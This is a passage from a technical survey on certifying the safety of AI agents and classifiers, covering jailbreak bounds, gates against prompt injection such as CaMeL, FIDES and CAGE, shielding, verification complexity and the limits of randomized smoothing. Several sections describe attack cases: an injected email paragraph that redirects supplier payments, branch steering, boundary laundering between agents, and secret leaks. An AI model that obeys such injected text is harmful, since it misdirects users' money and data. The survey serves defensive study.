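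The experiments show the same problem. For Llama 2, the paper reports β = 0.79 and p = 0.78, which cannot both be true worst cases. Liu and colleagues estimate the persistence values from 100 samples per cluster, not from the most damaging messages an adversary could find. Their printed algorithm also contains an error. It sets the value of every cluster except the starting one to zero and later takes the minimum over all clusters, so the combined bound would always be zero, but the paper reports 0.36 for Llama 2 over five turns.

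The reported lower bound on the probability that GPT-4o stays safe is 0.55 over five turns and 0.32 over ten, against an adversary who may change up to five characters in each message. The models stayed safe more often than their bounds require in tests with Crescendo, an attack that gradually escalates its requests. These tests used fixed, hand-written conversations, so they cannot confirm a worst-case bound, although Liu and colleagues take the result as support for theirs.

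A long task needs far higher values of p. Under the simple bound, an agent needs p = 0.9995 to stay safe with probability 0.9 over 200 steps. Showing that p is this high in a single situation, with one fixed message, would take about 5,700 trials without a failure. The bound requires p to be this high in every safe state and for every allowed message.

### An injected paragraph

Prompt injection, in which an attacker hides instructions in the data, is a more pressing threat for an assistant that reads email. For example, an attacker could insert a fluent 40-word paragraph into a supplier's email, saying that the supplier has changed banks and asking for all future payments to go to a new account.

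Certificates that allow five changed characters or two replaced words do not cover this attack paragraph. SmoothLLM assumes that random changes disrupt an attack, but that assumption fails here because the paragraph would still be readable. ToolCert samples only tool descriptions.

Erase-and-check comes closest, because it can erase a whole block of text. But erasing the stranger's paragraph leaves an ordinary email, with nothing for the filter to flag. The paragraph may also look harmless on its own. A request to change account details is normal when it comes from the user, and is dangerous here only because a stranger wrote it.

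The assistant could work out its action for the email as received and for every version with one block of up to d tokens erased, and act only if all these actions agree. If the attacker inserted a single block of at most d tokens, one of the versions is the clean email, so a deterministic assistant would either do what it would have done without the attack or stop.

This certificate would hold against fluent text, but it would rarely be useful. When d is 50, the assistant would have to process almost 24,000 versions of a 500-token email. It would also refuse to pay most legitimate invoices, because erasing the amount or the account number changes the payment. And if the attacker wrote the whole email, there is no clean version to recover.

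In *CAGE*, Delattre, Wang and Cao (2026) certify the decision whether to allow an action the model has proposed, based on a few typed fields in a tool's result, such as a risk score and the name of the service that produced it. They consider it infeasible to smooth a classifier that reads the agent's whole transcript, because text is high-dimensional, discrete and unstable in meaning. The score can vary only within a stated limit, and allowing for one wrong category leaves 8 to 18 combinations to check. The check never reads untrusted text, though such text can still influence what the model proposes.

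## Can the guarantee be put around the model instead of inside it?

A gate checks each action the model proposes before it runs. If the gate lets through only actions that satisfy a rule, the rule holds whatever the model has read and however it reached its decision. The proof then concerns the gate and the tools, which are ordinary software, and the language model does not need to be certified. But someone has to write a correct rule, and the gate has to rely on information that an attacker cannot alter.

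### Shields for learned policies

Researchers built gates of this kind for reinforcement learning before language-model agents became common. Alshiekh, Bloem and colleagues call theirs a shield (*Safe Reinforcement Learning via Shielding*, 2017). A program computes the shield in advance from a safety specification and a simplified model of the environment. This model lists the possible outcomes of each action but doesn't need their probabilities.

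One of their examples is a controller that opens and closes the inlet valve of a 100-litre water tank. Between 1 and 2 litres flow in each second while the valve is open, and up to 1 litre flows out. The tank must never overflow or run dry, and after each change the valve has to keep its new setting for three seconds. The shield has to look more than one second ahead. Opening the valve at 95 litres does no harm in the first second, but six litres may flow in before the valve can close again, so the shield forbids opening it above 93 litres. It also keeps the valve open until the tank holds at least 4 litres, because up to 3 litres may drain before a closed valve can reopen.

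To find these limits, the program treats the task as a game between the controller and the environment. It first marks every state that violates the specification. It then marks every state from which the environment can force the game into a marked state, and repeats this step until it finds no more such states. The shield allows an action only if none of the states it could lead to is marked. For the tank, the game has 602 states.

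Alshiekh and colleagues prove that an agent behind the shield never breaks the specification, as long as the environment behaves as the model allows. They also prove that the shield forbids an action only if some environment that fits the model could then cause a violation. These results hold for an agent's network of any size or design. Unlike the general barrier condition, a shield also makes the agent take a safe action.

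In a simulation of a car driving around a block, a learning agent with a shield never crashed, while one without was still crashing at the end of training. In the Atari game Seaquest, the shield kept a submarine from running out of oxygen without lowering the agent's score. The agent saw only the screen, but the shield got the oxygen level and depth directly from the simulator. If a shield relied on the same false observations as the agent, it could fail too.

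Alshiekh and colleagues consider the need for an environment model to be the main drawback of shielding, but one that is unavoidable when an action's safety depends on the state. *Easy-to-Use Shielding for Reinforcement Learning* (2026) generates the model automatically for simulated grid worlds, including an opponent's worst moves. Nobody can generate such a model of a company's suppliers and customers. But the software that runs an agent can record where each piece of data came from, and a gate can use that record.

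### CaMeL on one email

CaMeL, which Debenedetti and colleagues at Google DeepMind introduced in 2025, works this way. Willison (2025), in *CaMeL offers a promising new direction for mitigating prompt injection attacks*, explains it with a request to find Bob's address in the user's latest email and send him a reminder about tomorrow's meeting:

1. A planning model reads the request but not the email. It writes a short program that fetches the email, extracts Bob's address and sends the reminder there.
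2. An interpreter runs the program. It fetches the email and marks it as untrusted, since anyone could have written it.
3. A second model reads the email and returns Bob's address. This model has no tools, and its answer must have the form of an email address.
4. The interpreter marks the address as untrusted too, because it came from the email.
5. Before sending the reminder, the interpreter applies a rule that the recipient must be trusted. If the address is not on the user's list of known addresses, it can ask the user to approve the message.

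Willison proposed the split between two models in 2023. Debenedetti and colleagues pointed out that, even with the split, a sentence hidden in the email can make the second model return the attacker's address. The program then follows the plan and sends the reminder there. CaMeL prevents this by tracking where the address came from.

The planning model writes the program before the system fetches the email, so injected text cannot add a step such as forwarding the whole inbox. This follows from the design, so it holds however long or fluent the text is and requires no perturbation budget. But injected text can still alter a value inside the plan and, if the plan contains several branches, determine which one the program takes. *Can CaMeLs Talk?* (Peters-Gill, Semler and colleagues, 2026) calls this control over branches "branch steering".

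Suppose the user asks the assistant to pay a supplier's latest invoice, and the email contains the paragraph about a new bank account. The program extracts the amount and the account number, and the paragraph changes the account number it extracts. A rule that the account number must come from a trusted source blocks this payment, but it also blocks payment of genuine invoices, because their account numbers come from emails too. The company can avoid this by keeping a list of its suppliers' accounts, or by asking an employee to approve each payment. Debenedetti and colleagues, whom Willison quotes, say that prompt injection is not fully solved, because users have to write and maintain the rules, and frequent requests for approval wear them down. Willison adds that tired users may start to approve everything.

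### What the separation costs

AgentDojo, the usual benchmark for these systems, has 97 ordinary tasks in four simulated settings and hides attacks in the data the agent reads. *SecureClaw* (2026) reports a run of CaMeL in which none of 629 attacks succeeded, but the agent completed only 29 of the 97 tasks without any attacks. SecureClaw's own system completed 59, though a few attacks got through. *Kairos* (2026) tested three models. With one of them, CaMeL completed 37.0% of tasks under attack, and 0.4% of attacks succeeded. With the same model, Progent, which checks each tool call against written rules, completed 70.2% and let 5.4% of attacks succeed. Both sets of figures come from teams with competing systems.

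Part of CaMeL's loss in task success comes from fixing the plan in advance. Peters-Gill and colleagues ran CaMeL without any security rules on AssetOpsBench, where several agents share tasks about industrial equipment. Success fell by 21.6 percentage points on average across five models, and by 13.4 points for the two strongest, Claude Fable 5 and GPT-5.5. Most failures arose because the planning model had to commit to a program before seeing any data. The security rules add to the loss. Garby, Gordon and Sands (2026) found in *The LLMbda Calculus* that turning them on halved CaMeL's success on AgentDojo's banking tasks.

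Microsoft's FIDES, which Costa, Köpf and colleagues (2025), in *Securing AI Agents with Information-Flow Control*, describe, lets the agent plan step by step. After each tool call, the software replaces the untrusted parts of the result with variable names, so the planning model can pass an email on without reading it. Every value carries two labels, one for whether it is trusted and one for who may read it. A text that combines two sources is trusted only if both sources are, and only people who may read both may read the result. Before each tool call, the software checks two kinds of rules:

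- An action with consequences may go ahead only if no untrusted data influenced it.
- Data may go only to people who are allowed to read it.

Operators can relax the first rule for individual values. For example, they may let a message's text come from an untrusted web page as long as the recipient does not.

Sometimes the planning model needs information from untrusted data, such as whether an email asks for a meeting. It can send the question to a second model whose output is restricted to yes or no. An attacker who wrote the email can still flip the answer, but cannot use it to pass an instruction to the planning model.

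Costa and colleagues tested FIDES on AgentDojo with GPT-4o. The table gives the percentage of tasks completed without an attack, and the number of successful attacks after they had removed cases that the benchmark misjudged:

| | Office work | Travel | Banking | Slack | Successful attacks |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary agent | 75.0 | 70.0 | 98.8 | 93.3 | 152 |
| Ordinary agent with rules | 37.0 | 73.0 | 37.5 | 20.0 | 0 |
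| FIDES without rules | 63.5 | 50.0 | 65.0 | 63.8 | 21 |
| FIDES with rules | 59.0 | 41.0 | 52.5 | 47.6 | 0 |

The rules alone stopped every attack, even for the ordinary agent. Hiding the untrusted data let agents complete more tasks under those rules, except in travel, where GPT-4o often struggled with the variables. With OpenAI's reasoning model o1, FIDES completed 68% of the travel tasks.

Compared with the ordinary agent without rules, FIDES lost 16 points in office work but about 46 in banking and Slack. The right sequence of actions depends on what the data contains in 5% of the office tasks and about 43% of the banking and Slack tasks. Many banking tasks tell the agent to read a file and follow its instructions, which the rules are meant to prevent. Willison (2025), in *Design Patterns for Securing LLM Agents against Prompt Injections*, summarises a paper whose authors openly accept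 this trade-off and propose deliberately limiting agents so that they can't solve arbitrary tasks.

The zeros in the table depend on correct labels. Costa and colleagues marked a data field as untrusted if any of AgentDojo's attacks used it, but a company has to label its data without knowing where attacks will come from.

### Gaps in the tracking

FIDES guarantees that secret data is not copied to the wrong reader, but an observer can still learn secrets from which actions the agent takes. If an agent calls a law firm's booking system only when a confidential file mentions a lawsuit, the booking reveals that the file mentions one. Costa and colleagues considered a stronger guarantee too restrictive because it would prohibit most outgoing actions once the agent had read anything secret.

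Garby and colleagues found a related leak in CaMeL. In a simplified version of their example, a program sets a flag to "rich", changes it to "not rich" if the user's bank balance is low, and emails a stranger if the flag still reads "rich". When the balance is high, the change never happens, so CaMeL never marks the flag as secret and the email goes out. An outsider can't write such a program because the planning model reads only the user's request, but the model could produce one by accident.

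To rule out such leaks, they designed LLMbda, a small programming language for agents in which every value has a label and every operation passes the labels on. They proved in Lean that untrusted inputs cannot influence trusted results, and that secrets cannot influence public ones, except by affecting whether the program finishes. The theorem covers agents that write and run their own code. On AgentDojo's banking tasks, an agent built in LLMbda did about as well as CaMeL without its rules, and two of 1,296 attacks succeeded. Those two need not contradict the theorem, because a program may explicitly declare an untrusted value to be trusted, and a badly chosen rule may permit a harmful action even when the labels are right.

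### Checking the plan before it runs

CaMeL applies its rules one tool call at a time, while the program is running, but some requirements concern the whole sequence of calls. For example, an agent that handles security alerts may have to get a person's approval before it disconnects a computer from the network. If the program contains no approval step, CaMeL could detect this only after all the earlier steps had run.

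Nikolaou, Eckhoff and colleagues (2026), in *CaMeLoT*, check the program first. Their software turns it into a diagram of states, one for each step, and labels each state with the tool in use and the origin of its inputs. It ignores the conditions on branches and loops, so the diagram includes both sides of every branch and any number of rounds of every loop. A model checker, a program that examines all paths through such a diagram, then tests requirements in temporal logic, such as

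AG(disconnect ⇒ approved) and AG(ticket opened ⇒ AF(ticket resolved or escalated)).

AG means "at every point on every path", and AF means "at some later point on every path". If a requirement fails, the checker returns a path that breaks it, and the planning model uses that path to rewrite the program.

The ticket requirement is unusual because it can be met only by taking an action. Requiring every path to include a certain action would rule out an assistant that never acts. However, the proof covers only the plan. When the program runs, CaMeL may still block the step or the tool may fail, leaving the ticket open.

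CaMeLoT could fully express 22 of CaMeL's 28 rules for AgentDojo. Most of the others depend on facts that nobody knows in advance, such as who can read a file at the moment when the agent shares it. Nikolaou and colleagues ran both systems on the 97 tasks without attacks, using Claude Haiku 4.5 and with almost all rewriting turned off:

| Result | Tasks |
|---|---|
| Both systems allowed the plan and it worked | 42 |
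| Only CaMeL allowed a working plan | 7 |
| Only CaMeLoT allowed a working plan | 9 |
| Both blocked the plan | 17 |
| Both allowed the plan but it did not do the task | 22 |

With both checks required, the agent would therefore have completed 42 tasks, seven fewer than with CaMeL alone. CaMeLoT blocks some safe plans because it treats any value of uncertain origin as untrusted. Some of these plans might pass if rewritten.

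Nikolaou and colleagues also had a language model work out the requirements from the user's request. The model correctly identified the necessary actions in 88 of the 97 tasks. In the other nine, the checker would have tested the plan against the wrong requirement.

### When agents give each other instructions

The separation can fail when one agent delegates work to others, even if CaMeL protects each of them. Each planning model trusts its user's instructions, and a subordinate agent's user is another agent. If the coordinating agent includes text from a document in its instructions, the subordinate's planning model treats that text as trusted. Peters-Gill and colleagues call this boundary laundering. They prove that in any hierarchy of two or more agents with at least one untrusted tool, some request will trigger it if the agents can include tool results in their instructions.

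Their remedy, multi-CaMeL, gives each agent one channel for instructions and another for data. The interpreter refuses any instruction that depends on a tool's output, and data keeps its labels when it moves to another agent. They tested this on a multi-agent version of AgentDojo, with 949 attacks on each of five models. On average, 12.9% of attacks succeeded without CaMeL, 0.2% with CaMeL on each agent separately, and none with multi-CaMeL. Every attack that got past the separate CaMeL agents used boundary laundering. The attacks came from a single-agent benchmark, so the 0.2% doesn't show how often attacks aimed at this weakness would succeed.

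On AssetOpsBench, multi-CaMeL lowered success by an average of 3.2 points more than separate CaMeL agents did. Like CaMeL, it also has trouble with branches that a program does not take, so the current software may fail to enforce the separation in those cases.

### A certificate for each allowed action

CaMeL and FIDES check where a value came from, but not whether it is correct. A trusted service can still return an outdated score, or other software can mislabel it. CAGE, the gate that Delattre and colleagues propose, covers such errors. It is also the closest counterpart, for an agent's actions, to a classifier certificate.

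For a tool result z, let B(z) contain every result that differs from z in at most one category, such as the name of the service, and whose numbers lie within a distance ε of those in z. CAGE allows an action a only if

Safe(z′, a) holds for every z′ in B(z).

Suppose an agent wants to approve a transaction after a credit check returns a risk score of 0.46. The rule allows approval for scores up to 0.60 after a credit check, but only up to 0.52 after a sanctions screening. The score may have drifted by up to 0.10, and it may actually be a mislabeled result from the sanctions screening.

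| What may be wrong | Highest possible score | Limit | Safe to approve? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 0.46 | 0.60 | Yes |
| The score | 0.56 | 0.60 | Yes |
| The label | 0.46 | 0.52 | Yes |
| Both | 0.56 | 0.52 | No |

A gate that tested for the two errors separately would approve the transaction. The example therefore proves that two separate certificates do not imply a joint one, which Delattre and colleagues call non-composition. In general, let the higher limit be q and the lower one q − Δ. A score x passes the test for drift if x ≤ q − ε and the test for a wrong label if x ≤ q − Δ, but it is safe against both errors together only if x ≤ q − Δ − ε. The unsafe scores that pass both tests fill a range of length min(Δ, ε), which in this example runs from just above 0.42 to 0.50.

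CAGE avoids the problem by trying every allowed category and finding the worst numbers for each. If the rule is a program that compares a weighted sum w·x with a limit b, the worst case has a simple formula, and CAGE checks that w·x + ε‖w‖ ≤ b. If the rule exists only as labelled examples, CAGE trains a network to imitate it and certifies the network, using either a Lipschitz bound or randomized smoothing. The certificate then covers the network's decision, which may differ from the real rule's.

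Delattre and colleagues tested this on card transactions with a rule they wrote. Of 10,000 cases, 6,032 were safe as recorded but unsafe for some other result in B(z). An ordinary gate that applies the exact rule to the recorded result allows all of these by definition, and a language model acting as judge allowed 92%. CAGE with the exact rule allowed none. The Lipschitz version allowed 1.5%, and 8.2% of all the actions it certified were unsafe for some result in B(z), because its network had learned the rule imperfectly.

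The gap was wider when the rule depended on whether a transaction was actually fraudulent, which no program can compute. Under attack, an ordinary learned gate let through about 48% of the fraud, the Lipschitz version 41% and the smoothed version 4.4%. The smoothed version certified 40% of the legitimate transactions and the Lipschitz version 72%.

CAGE also refuses many actions, as any sound gate must near the limit. On ordinary traffic, the exact version cleared 57% of decisions about card transactions and 46% of those about monitoring data, and left the rest to a person. Some of the refused actions broke the rule, so the share refused overstates how many acceptable actions were blocked. The versions with learned rules cleared only 2% to 14%.

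The allowance for drift is an estimate. Delattre and colleagues introduced faults into the software that assembles tool results, and chose ε = 0.10 to cover at least 95% of the remaining numerical errors. For card data, the drift exceeded this allowance once a record was about ten seconds old. As they let the gate accept older records, the share of unsafe approvals rose from 1.8% to 7.1%, although every certificate was still correct for its stated B(z).

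It is also unclear how often the combined error matters in practice. Some limits do depend on a category, such as the income ceilings for French social housing, which vary by zone. But Delattre and colleagues searched for such limits in deployed agent systems and found no documented case.

CAGE and CaMeL protect against different problems. CAGE would not stop the false invoice, because the attacker can choose any account number and isn't limited to small errors. CaMeL would allow the transaction in the table if the service were a trusted source, because it does not account for possible errors in the score or label.

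### Whether the rule is right

A gate enforces its rule exactly as written. *The Same Zero* (2026) describes a gate that checked who would receive a message or payment by inspecting fields with names such as "recipient", "to" and "account". AgentDojo's email tool names its fields "recipients", "cc" and "bcc", so the gate missed them. Only three of 576 attacks succeeded, and all three changed the user's password, so the low attack rate did not reveal that the gate overlooked email recipients.

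The rule also has to cover every way of producing the same effect. Delattre and colleagues cite a test of existing permission systems in which an agent could make a forbidden change through a route the gate did not check. Even a rule that covers every route can miss harm that builds up over several actions. A limit of £100 per payment allows ten payments of £90 to the same stranger. A shield can prevent this if its specification includes the running total, but CAGE certifies each decision separately.

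## How much computation does certification need?

A gate that compares a few numbers with a limit needs almost no computing power, but certifying a neural network needs far more. An exact answer about a single decision can take exponentially long, and no program can answer every question about a closed loop that runs forever. Randomized smoothing avoids both problems, but it needs many runs of the network and protects large images poorly against small changes to every pixel.

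### Exact verification of one decision

Katz, Barrett and colleagues proved in *Reluplex* that finding an input that violates a property of a ReLU network is NP-complete. Their proof encodes a logic puzzle called 3-SAT in a network. The puzzle is a list of clauses such as "a or b or not c", and the task is to choose true or false for each letter so that every clause is true. With 1 for true and 0 for false, the network works as follows:

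1. It computes "not c" as 1 − c.
2. For a clause with the terms q₁, q₂ and q₃, it computes y = 1 − ReLU(1 − q₁ − q₂ − q₃). If all three terms are 0, y is 0. Otherwise y is exactly 1, however many of the terms are 1.
3. It adds up the y values of all n clauses.

The output reaches n only if every clause is true, so proving that it never reaches n means proving that the puzzle has no solution. A fast verifier that worked on every network would therefore solve every 3-SAT puzzle quickly, and no known method can do that.

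A real network's inputs can take any value, so the encoding must also force each one to be 0 or 1. The condition in the original proof doesn't do this, because it also accepts 0.5. The condition ReLU(x − ½) + ReLU(½ − x) = ½ works because the left side is the distance between x and ½. Schilling and Zimmermann (2024), in *The Reachability Problem for Neural-Network Control Systems*, credit Sälzer and Lange with repairing the proof.

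A counterexample is easy to check, but if a widely held conjecture in complexity theory is right, a proof that none exists may have to be exponentially long for some networks. This limits the checkable proofs that the organisers of the verification competition hope to require.

NP-completeness concerns the hardest possible networks, and a trained network may be easier to certify. The ACAS Xu networks have 300 ReLUs each, which allows about 10⁹⁰ combinations of on and off. The runs that finished in 2017 averaged between 570 and 550,000 splits per network, depending on the property. *Towards Proving the Adversarial Robustness of Deep Neural Networks* (2017) explains that the program first ignores the ReLUs and solves the remaining linear problem, so it can often avoid splitting on most of the ReLUs. Five runs still timed out, and there is no theoretical way to predict which runs will.

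Incomplete methods avoid the exponential running time because they may stop without an answer. Computing interval bounds takes about as much computation as running the network twice.

An agent that keeps meeting new states would benefit from a certificate that covers every possible input. Katz and colleagues express this property by placing two copies of the network side by side and checking whether similar inputs can produce different outputs. This doubles the number of ReLUs and removes the restriction to a small region. They could prove the property only for small networks.

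### Closed loops

A verifier can check a fixed number of steps by chaining together one copy of the controller and the dynamics per step. *LTL Verification of Memoryful Neural Agents* (Hosseini, Lomuscio and Paoletti, 2025) proves that this problem is decidable when the controller and dynamics are piecewise linear, meaning that a program can always answer it eventually. The result covers systems of several agents, including agents with memory. The number of variables grows in proportion to the number of steps, but the number of cases can grow exponentially. A controller with 20 unstable neurons gives up to about a million cases for one step and up to 2¹⁰⁰⁰ for 50 steps.

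Without a time limit, the problem becomes undecidable, so no program can give the right answer in every case. Schilling and Zimmermann prove this with a network that runs programs with two counters and three kinds of instruction: add 1 to a counter, subtract 1, or jump to another line if a counter is 0. Such programs can carry out any computation. The network's three inputs are the current line number and the two counters, and its three outputs are their values after the next instruction. The environment passes the outputs back as the next state.

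If the last line of the program is labeled "unsafe", a verifier that always gave the right answer could determine whether any program reaches its last line, which Turing proved impossible in 1936. The network needs only six hidden layers, and the loop has a single starting state and no disturbances.

Korda (2021), in *Stability and performance verification of dynamical systems controlled by neural networks*, proves that stability is also undecidable for linear systems with a ReLU controller. No program can therefore calculate in advance how complicated a Lyapunov function may need to be, because a search up to that limit would decide whether the system is stable. Korda's method still found certificates for systems with up to 50 state variables.

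These proofs rely on exact numbers. *Reachability in Injective Piecewise Affine Maps* (2023) notes that the problem is undecidable even for piecewise linear rules on a bounded part of the plane, so bounding the state does not help. If a computer rounds every state to a fixed number of digits, a program could in principle check all of the finitely many states, as it could for the cart. But a system with 12 state variables of 32 bits each has 2³⁸⁴ possible states, too many to check one by one.

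Particular systems can also be proved safe even though the general problem is undecidable. The cart's safety proof covers unlimited time by checking one step from every state in a region. *Provably Safe Neural Network Controllers via Differential Dynamic Logic* (2024) uses the same kind of induction to prove a whole loop safe with a single check of the network. Hosseini and colleagues search for such regions automatically, although the search may end without an answer. Schilling and Zimmermann show that, for a broad class of systems, a program can find any violation that exists by trying one step, then two, and so on, but the program never stops if the system is safe.

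Designing an agent that cannot see the full state is undecidable in general, but certifying a finished policy does not require finding the best one. *Decision-Theoretic Planning* (2011) reports undecidability for plans of unlimited length and adds that finding even near-optimal plans for discounted rewards is undecidable. The second claim must be wrong when the numbers of states, actions and observations are finite. At γ = 0.99, with rewards between 0 and 1, everything after the first 1,000 steps adds less than 0.005 to the total, so a program could in principle try every plan of that length. Limiting the agent's memory can also help. *POMDPs under Probabilistic Semantics* (2013) describes a class of problems that is undecidable for agents with unlimited memory but decidable in exponential time for agents with finite memory.

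### Smoothing large images

Smoothing gives a bound instead of an exact answer, so these results do not apply to it. However, its guarantees are weak for the ℓ∞ distance when images have many pixels. If an attacker changes each of d pixel values by ε, the change has ℓ2 length ε√d. An ℓ2 certificate with radius R therefore covers an ℓ∞ change of only R/√d.

A grey Atari frame of 84 by 84 pixels has 7,056 values. With σ = 0.5 and p = 0.9, the ℓ2 radius is 0.64. Dividing this by 84, the square root of 7,056, gives an ℓ∞ radius of 0.0076, or about two of the 255 brightness levels. To cover a change of eight levels, the ℓ2 radius would have to be (8/255) × 84 = 2.6, which at the same p requires a σ of about 2.1, roughly twice the range from black to white.

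The same ℓ2 radius of 1.0 covers less and less as images grow:

| Image | Values | Square root | ℓ∞ radius in brightness levels |
|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10, 32 × 32, colour | 3,072 | 55 | 4.6 |
| Atari, 84 × 84, grey | 7,056 | 84 | 3.0 |
| ImageNet, 224 × 224, colour | 150,528 | 388 | 0.66 |
| HD video, 1,920 × 1,080, colour | 6,220,800 | 2,494 | 0.10 |

Three papers from 2020 showed that other kinds of noise cannot do much better than Gaussian noise. *Curse of Dimensionality on Randomized Smoothing for Certifiable Robustness* (Kumar, Levine and colleagues, 2020) studied noise drawn independently for each pixel. Its worst case is a classifier that depends only on the sum of all the pixel values. As the input dimension d grows, the attack's effect on that sum grows faster than the noise in it, just as the effect of a steady sensor error does over a long episode.

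*Random Smoothing Might be Unable to Certify ℓ∞ Robustness for High-Dimensional Images* (Blum, Dick and colleagues, 2020) shows that to guarantee a fixed ℓ∞ radius for every classifier, the noise variance must grow in proportion to d for at least 99% of the pixels. This holds for any noise distribution, including noise correlated between pixels. *Randomized Smoothing of All Shapes and Sizes* (2020) extends the limit to noise that depends on the image. The only exception is noise so strong that no classifier could reliably tell very different images apart.

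However, larger images can sometimes tolerate stronger noise. If we double an image's width and height by replacing each pixel with four copies, a network can average the copies and halve the noise. It can then tolerate twice the σ, which exactly offsets the doubling of √d. Real photographs contain some new detail at higher resolution, so they gain less.

The limit applies to methods that use only p, the share of noisy copies with the leading label. In *Double Sampling Randomized Smoothing*, Li, Zhang and colleagues (2022) also measure this share under a second noise distribution. They prove an ℓ2 radius of at least 0.02σ√d for large d, which gives an ℓ∞ radius of 0.02σ whatever the size of the image. For an ImageNet picture, the ℓ2 radius would be 7.8σ, about twice what ordinary smoothing can certify when 100,000 copies all get the same label. For an Atari frame, it would be 1.7σ, which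 ordinary smoothing reaches when p is about 0.95.

This theorem assumes that the classifier is right on almost every noisy copy whose noise is below a certain length. In the experiments, the radii grew in line with the theory with 200,000 to 800,000 copies per image, and with 100,000 they still exceeded those of earlier methods. *Mitigating the Curse of Dimensionality for Certified Robustness via Dual Randomized Smoothing* (2024), which is different from the 2025 method with a similar name, eases the limit by adding noise in a lower-dimensional space. Bound propagation works with the ℓ∞ distance directly and avoids the conversion, which helps explain why it could certify every step of Pong.

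### Error rates over many decisions

At the usual error rate of 0.001, an agent that certifies 10,000 decisions by smoothing may issue about ten false certificates. Delattre and colleagues warn that, because these errors add up, the confidence of their smoothed gate holds for one decision but not over a whole deployment.

The remedy takes little computation. To keep the chance of any false certificate across 10,000 decisions at or below 1%, the operator divides 0.01 by 10,000 and sets the error rate at one in a million per decision. This works even if the mistakes are related, because the chance of at least one mistake is never more than the sum of the separate chances.

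For n unanimous copies and an error rate of α, the lower bound α^(1/n) stays the same if n grows in proportion to the logarithm of 1/α. Going from one in a thousand to one in a million doubles that logarithm, so it doubles the number of copies:

| Decisions | Error rate per decision | Unanimous copies for a bound of 0.993 |
|---|---|---|
| 1, at the usual rate | 10⁻³ | 1,000 |
| 10,000, with a 1% total risk | 10⁻⁶ | 2,000 |
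| 1 million, with a 1% total risk | 10⁻⁸ | 2,667 |
| 1 billion, with a 1% total risk | 10⁻¹¹ | 3,667 |

When the copies disagree, lowering the certificate's failure probability from one in a thousand to one in a million takes about 2.4 times as many copies. An operator with 1,000 copies that all agree can instead keep that number and accept a smaller radius, 2.21σ rather than 2.46σ.

### The price of 1,000 runs per action

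The estimates below are for a smoothed agent that runs its network 1,000 times for each action. Prices vary between providers, so I assume $2 per hour of computing and $1 per million input tokens for a large language model.

One ACAS Xu network, with six layers of 50 neurons, needs about 13,000 multiplications per run. A processor that performs a billion multiplications per second would finish 1,000 runs in 0.013 seconds. For an image network, the *RRISE* estimate of 1,500 hours for ImageNet covers 5 billion runs, or 1.08 seconds per 1,000 runs. Seferis and colleagues needed 38 seconds on four graphics processors for 1,000 runs of LLaVA 1.6, or 152 processor-seconds. A language-model agent that reads 10,000 tokens before each action would read 10 million tokens in 1,000 runs.

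| System | Use per action | Cost per action | Cost of 200 actions |
|---|---|---|---|
| ACAS Xu network | 0.013 seconds | $0.000007 | $0.0014 |
| ImageNet classifier | 1.08 seconds | $0.0006 | $0.12 |
| LLaVA 1.6 | 152 seconds | $0.08 | $17 |
| Large language model | 10 million tokens | $10 | $2,000 |

The last row leaves out the text that the model writes. With 100,000 copies per action, every figure would be 100 times higher.

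Speed matters as well as price. A robot that acts ten times a second with the image network would need 10,000 runs per second, or 11 graphics processors at the speed above. For a language model, even paying for the computation would not produce a certificate against most text attacks, because nobody has a suitable kind of noise for them.

### Ways to lower the cost

Training a network to be easier to verify reduces the exponential part of the computation. Cutting the number of unstable neurons from 60 to 20 lowers the maximum number of cases from about 10¹⁸ to a million.

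The computation needed to certify a small gate doesn't depend on the size of the model that proposes the action. In CAGE's exact version, it grows with the number of allowed categories, limits and numeric fields. With 18 combinations of categories, ten limits and five numeric fields, certification takes about 900 multiplications.

Having fewer inputs also helps smoothing, though not always enough. *Traffic-Aware Randomized Smoothing for LLM-Based Network Intrusion Detection* (2026) certifies a detector against attackers who can change only about 14 to 27 traffic features. Covering an ℓ∞ budget of 0.05 then requires an ℓ2 radius of only 0.19 to 0.26, but the paper's main results are for radii of 0.05 and 0.15, which are too small to cover that budget fully.

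Another approach is to predict the result of sampling. *RRISE* trains a second model to estimate the certified radius, so that a new input no longer needs thousands of runs. *Should We Pay This Much for Robustness?* proposes substitute certificates that take less computation and give "marginal" guarantees, which limit the share of mistakes over randomly drawn inputs. These guarantees are weaker than ordinary certificates, which apply to each input, because an attacker does not choose inputs at random.

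Certifying in advance saves the most computation. Verifying a region of states or computing a shield can take hours without slowing the agent down, although changes to the network or the environment may require new proofs. Policy smoothing also samples in advance. Its 10,000 test episodes of 200 steps take 2 million runs of the network, and afterwards the agent needs only one run per action. An agent that certifies every action with 1,000 noisy copies reaches 2 million runs in ten such episodes.

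## Which attacks would such certificates rule out, and which would remain?

An operator who can afford the computation still has to know what it buys. Each certificate excludes one kind of attack, and only under an assumption about the attacker or the environment:

| Threat | Certificate that covers it | What has to be true | Example it misses |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sensor noise | Action certificates, policy smoothing, reachable sets | Errors stay within the stated bound or budget | A sensor that fails completely |
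| Altered pixels | Smoothing, bound propagation | The changes are small | A sticker |
| Patches | Voting over partial views | The patch covers a limited part of the picture | The same patch at close range |
| Camera motion | Smoothing over camera positions, bounds on each pixel | The motion is small and the scene's geometry is known | A new object in the scene |
| Disturbed dynamics | Reachable sets, barrier functions, robust decision processes | The model is right and the disturbance has a known limit | A fault that the model omits |
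| Hostile opponents | Reachable sets or shields that allow every legal move | The game is small enough to analyse | Go |
| Injected text | A gate such as CaMeL | The labels and rules are right | A harmful action that the rules allow |
| Poisoned training data | Voting among separately trained models | The attacker altered few enough examples | A poisoned base model |
| No disturbance at all | Proofs about outcomes | The specification covers the harm | A harm that nobody listed |

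Certificates over the text itself cover only limited edits, such as a stated number of added tokens. The deterministic proofs also depend on the verifier accounting for floating-point rounding errors, which attackers can exploit.

### Patches

A patch attack changes a small area of the picture as much as the attacker likes. Turning a 32-by-32-pixel square from black to white in a greyscale image is a change with an ℓ2 length of 32, far beyond the radii of 1 or 2 that smoothing certifies for photographs.

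The usual certificate for patches comes from showing the classifier one narrow vertical strip of the picture at a time, with the rest blank, and taking a vote over all the strips. A patch can change only the votes of strips that overlap it. If a picture is 224 pixels wide and has 224 overlapping strips, each 19 pixels wide, a patch 32 pixels wide touches at most 50 of them. In the worst case, all 50 votes move from the leading label to the runner-up, which cuts the lead by 100, so the patch cannot change the result if the label leads by more than 100 votes. This proof uses no random noise and has no error rate.

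*Certified Patch Robustness via Smoothed Vision Transformers* (2021) made the method practical by using transformers that can skip the blank parts of each view. Its models were about as accurate as standard models on ordinary pictures, and only two to five times slower than a common image network.

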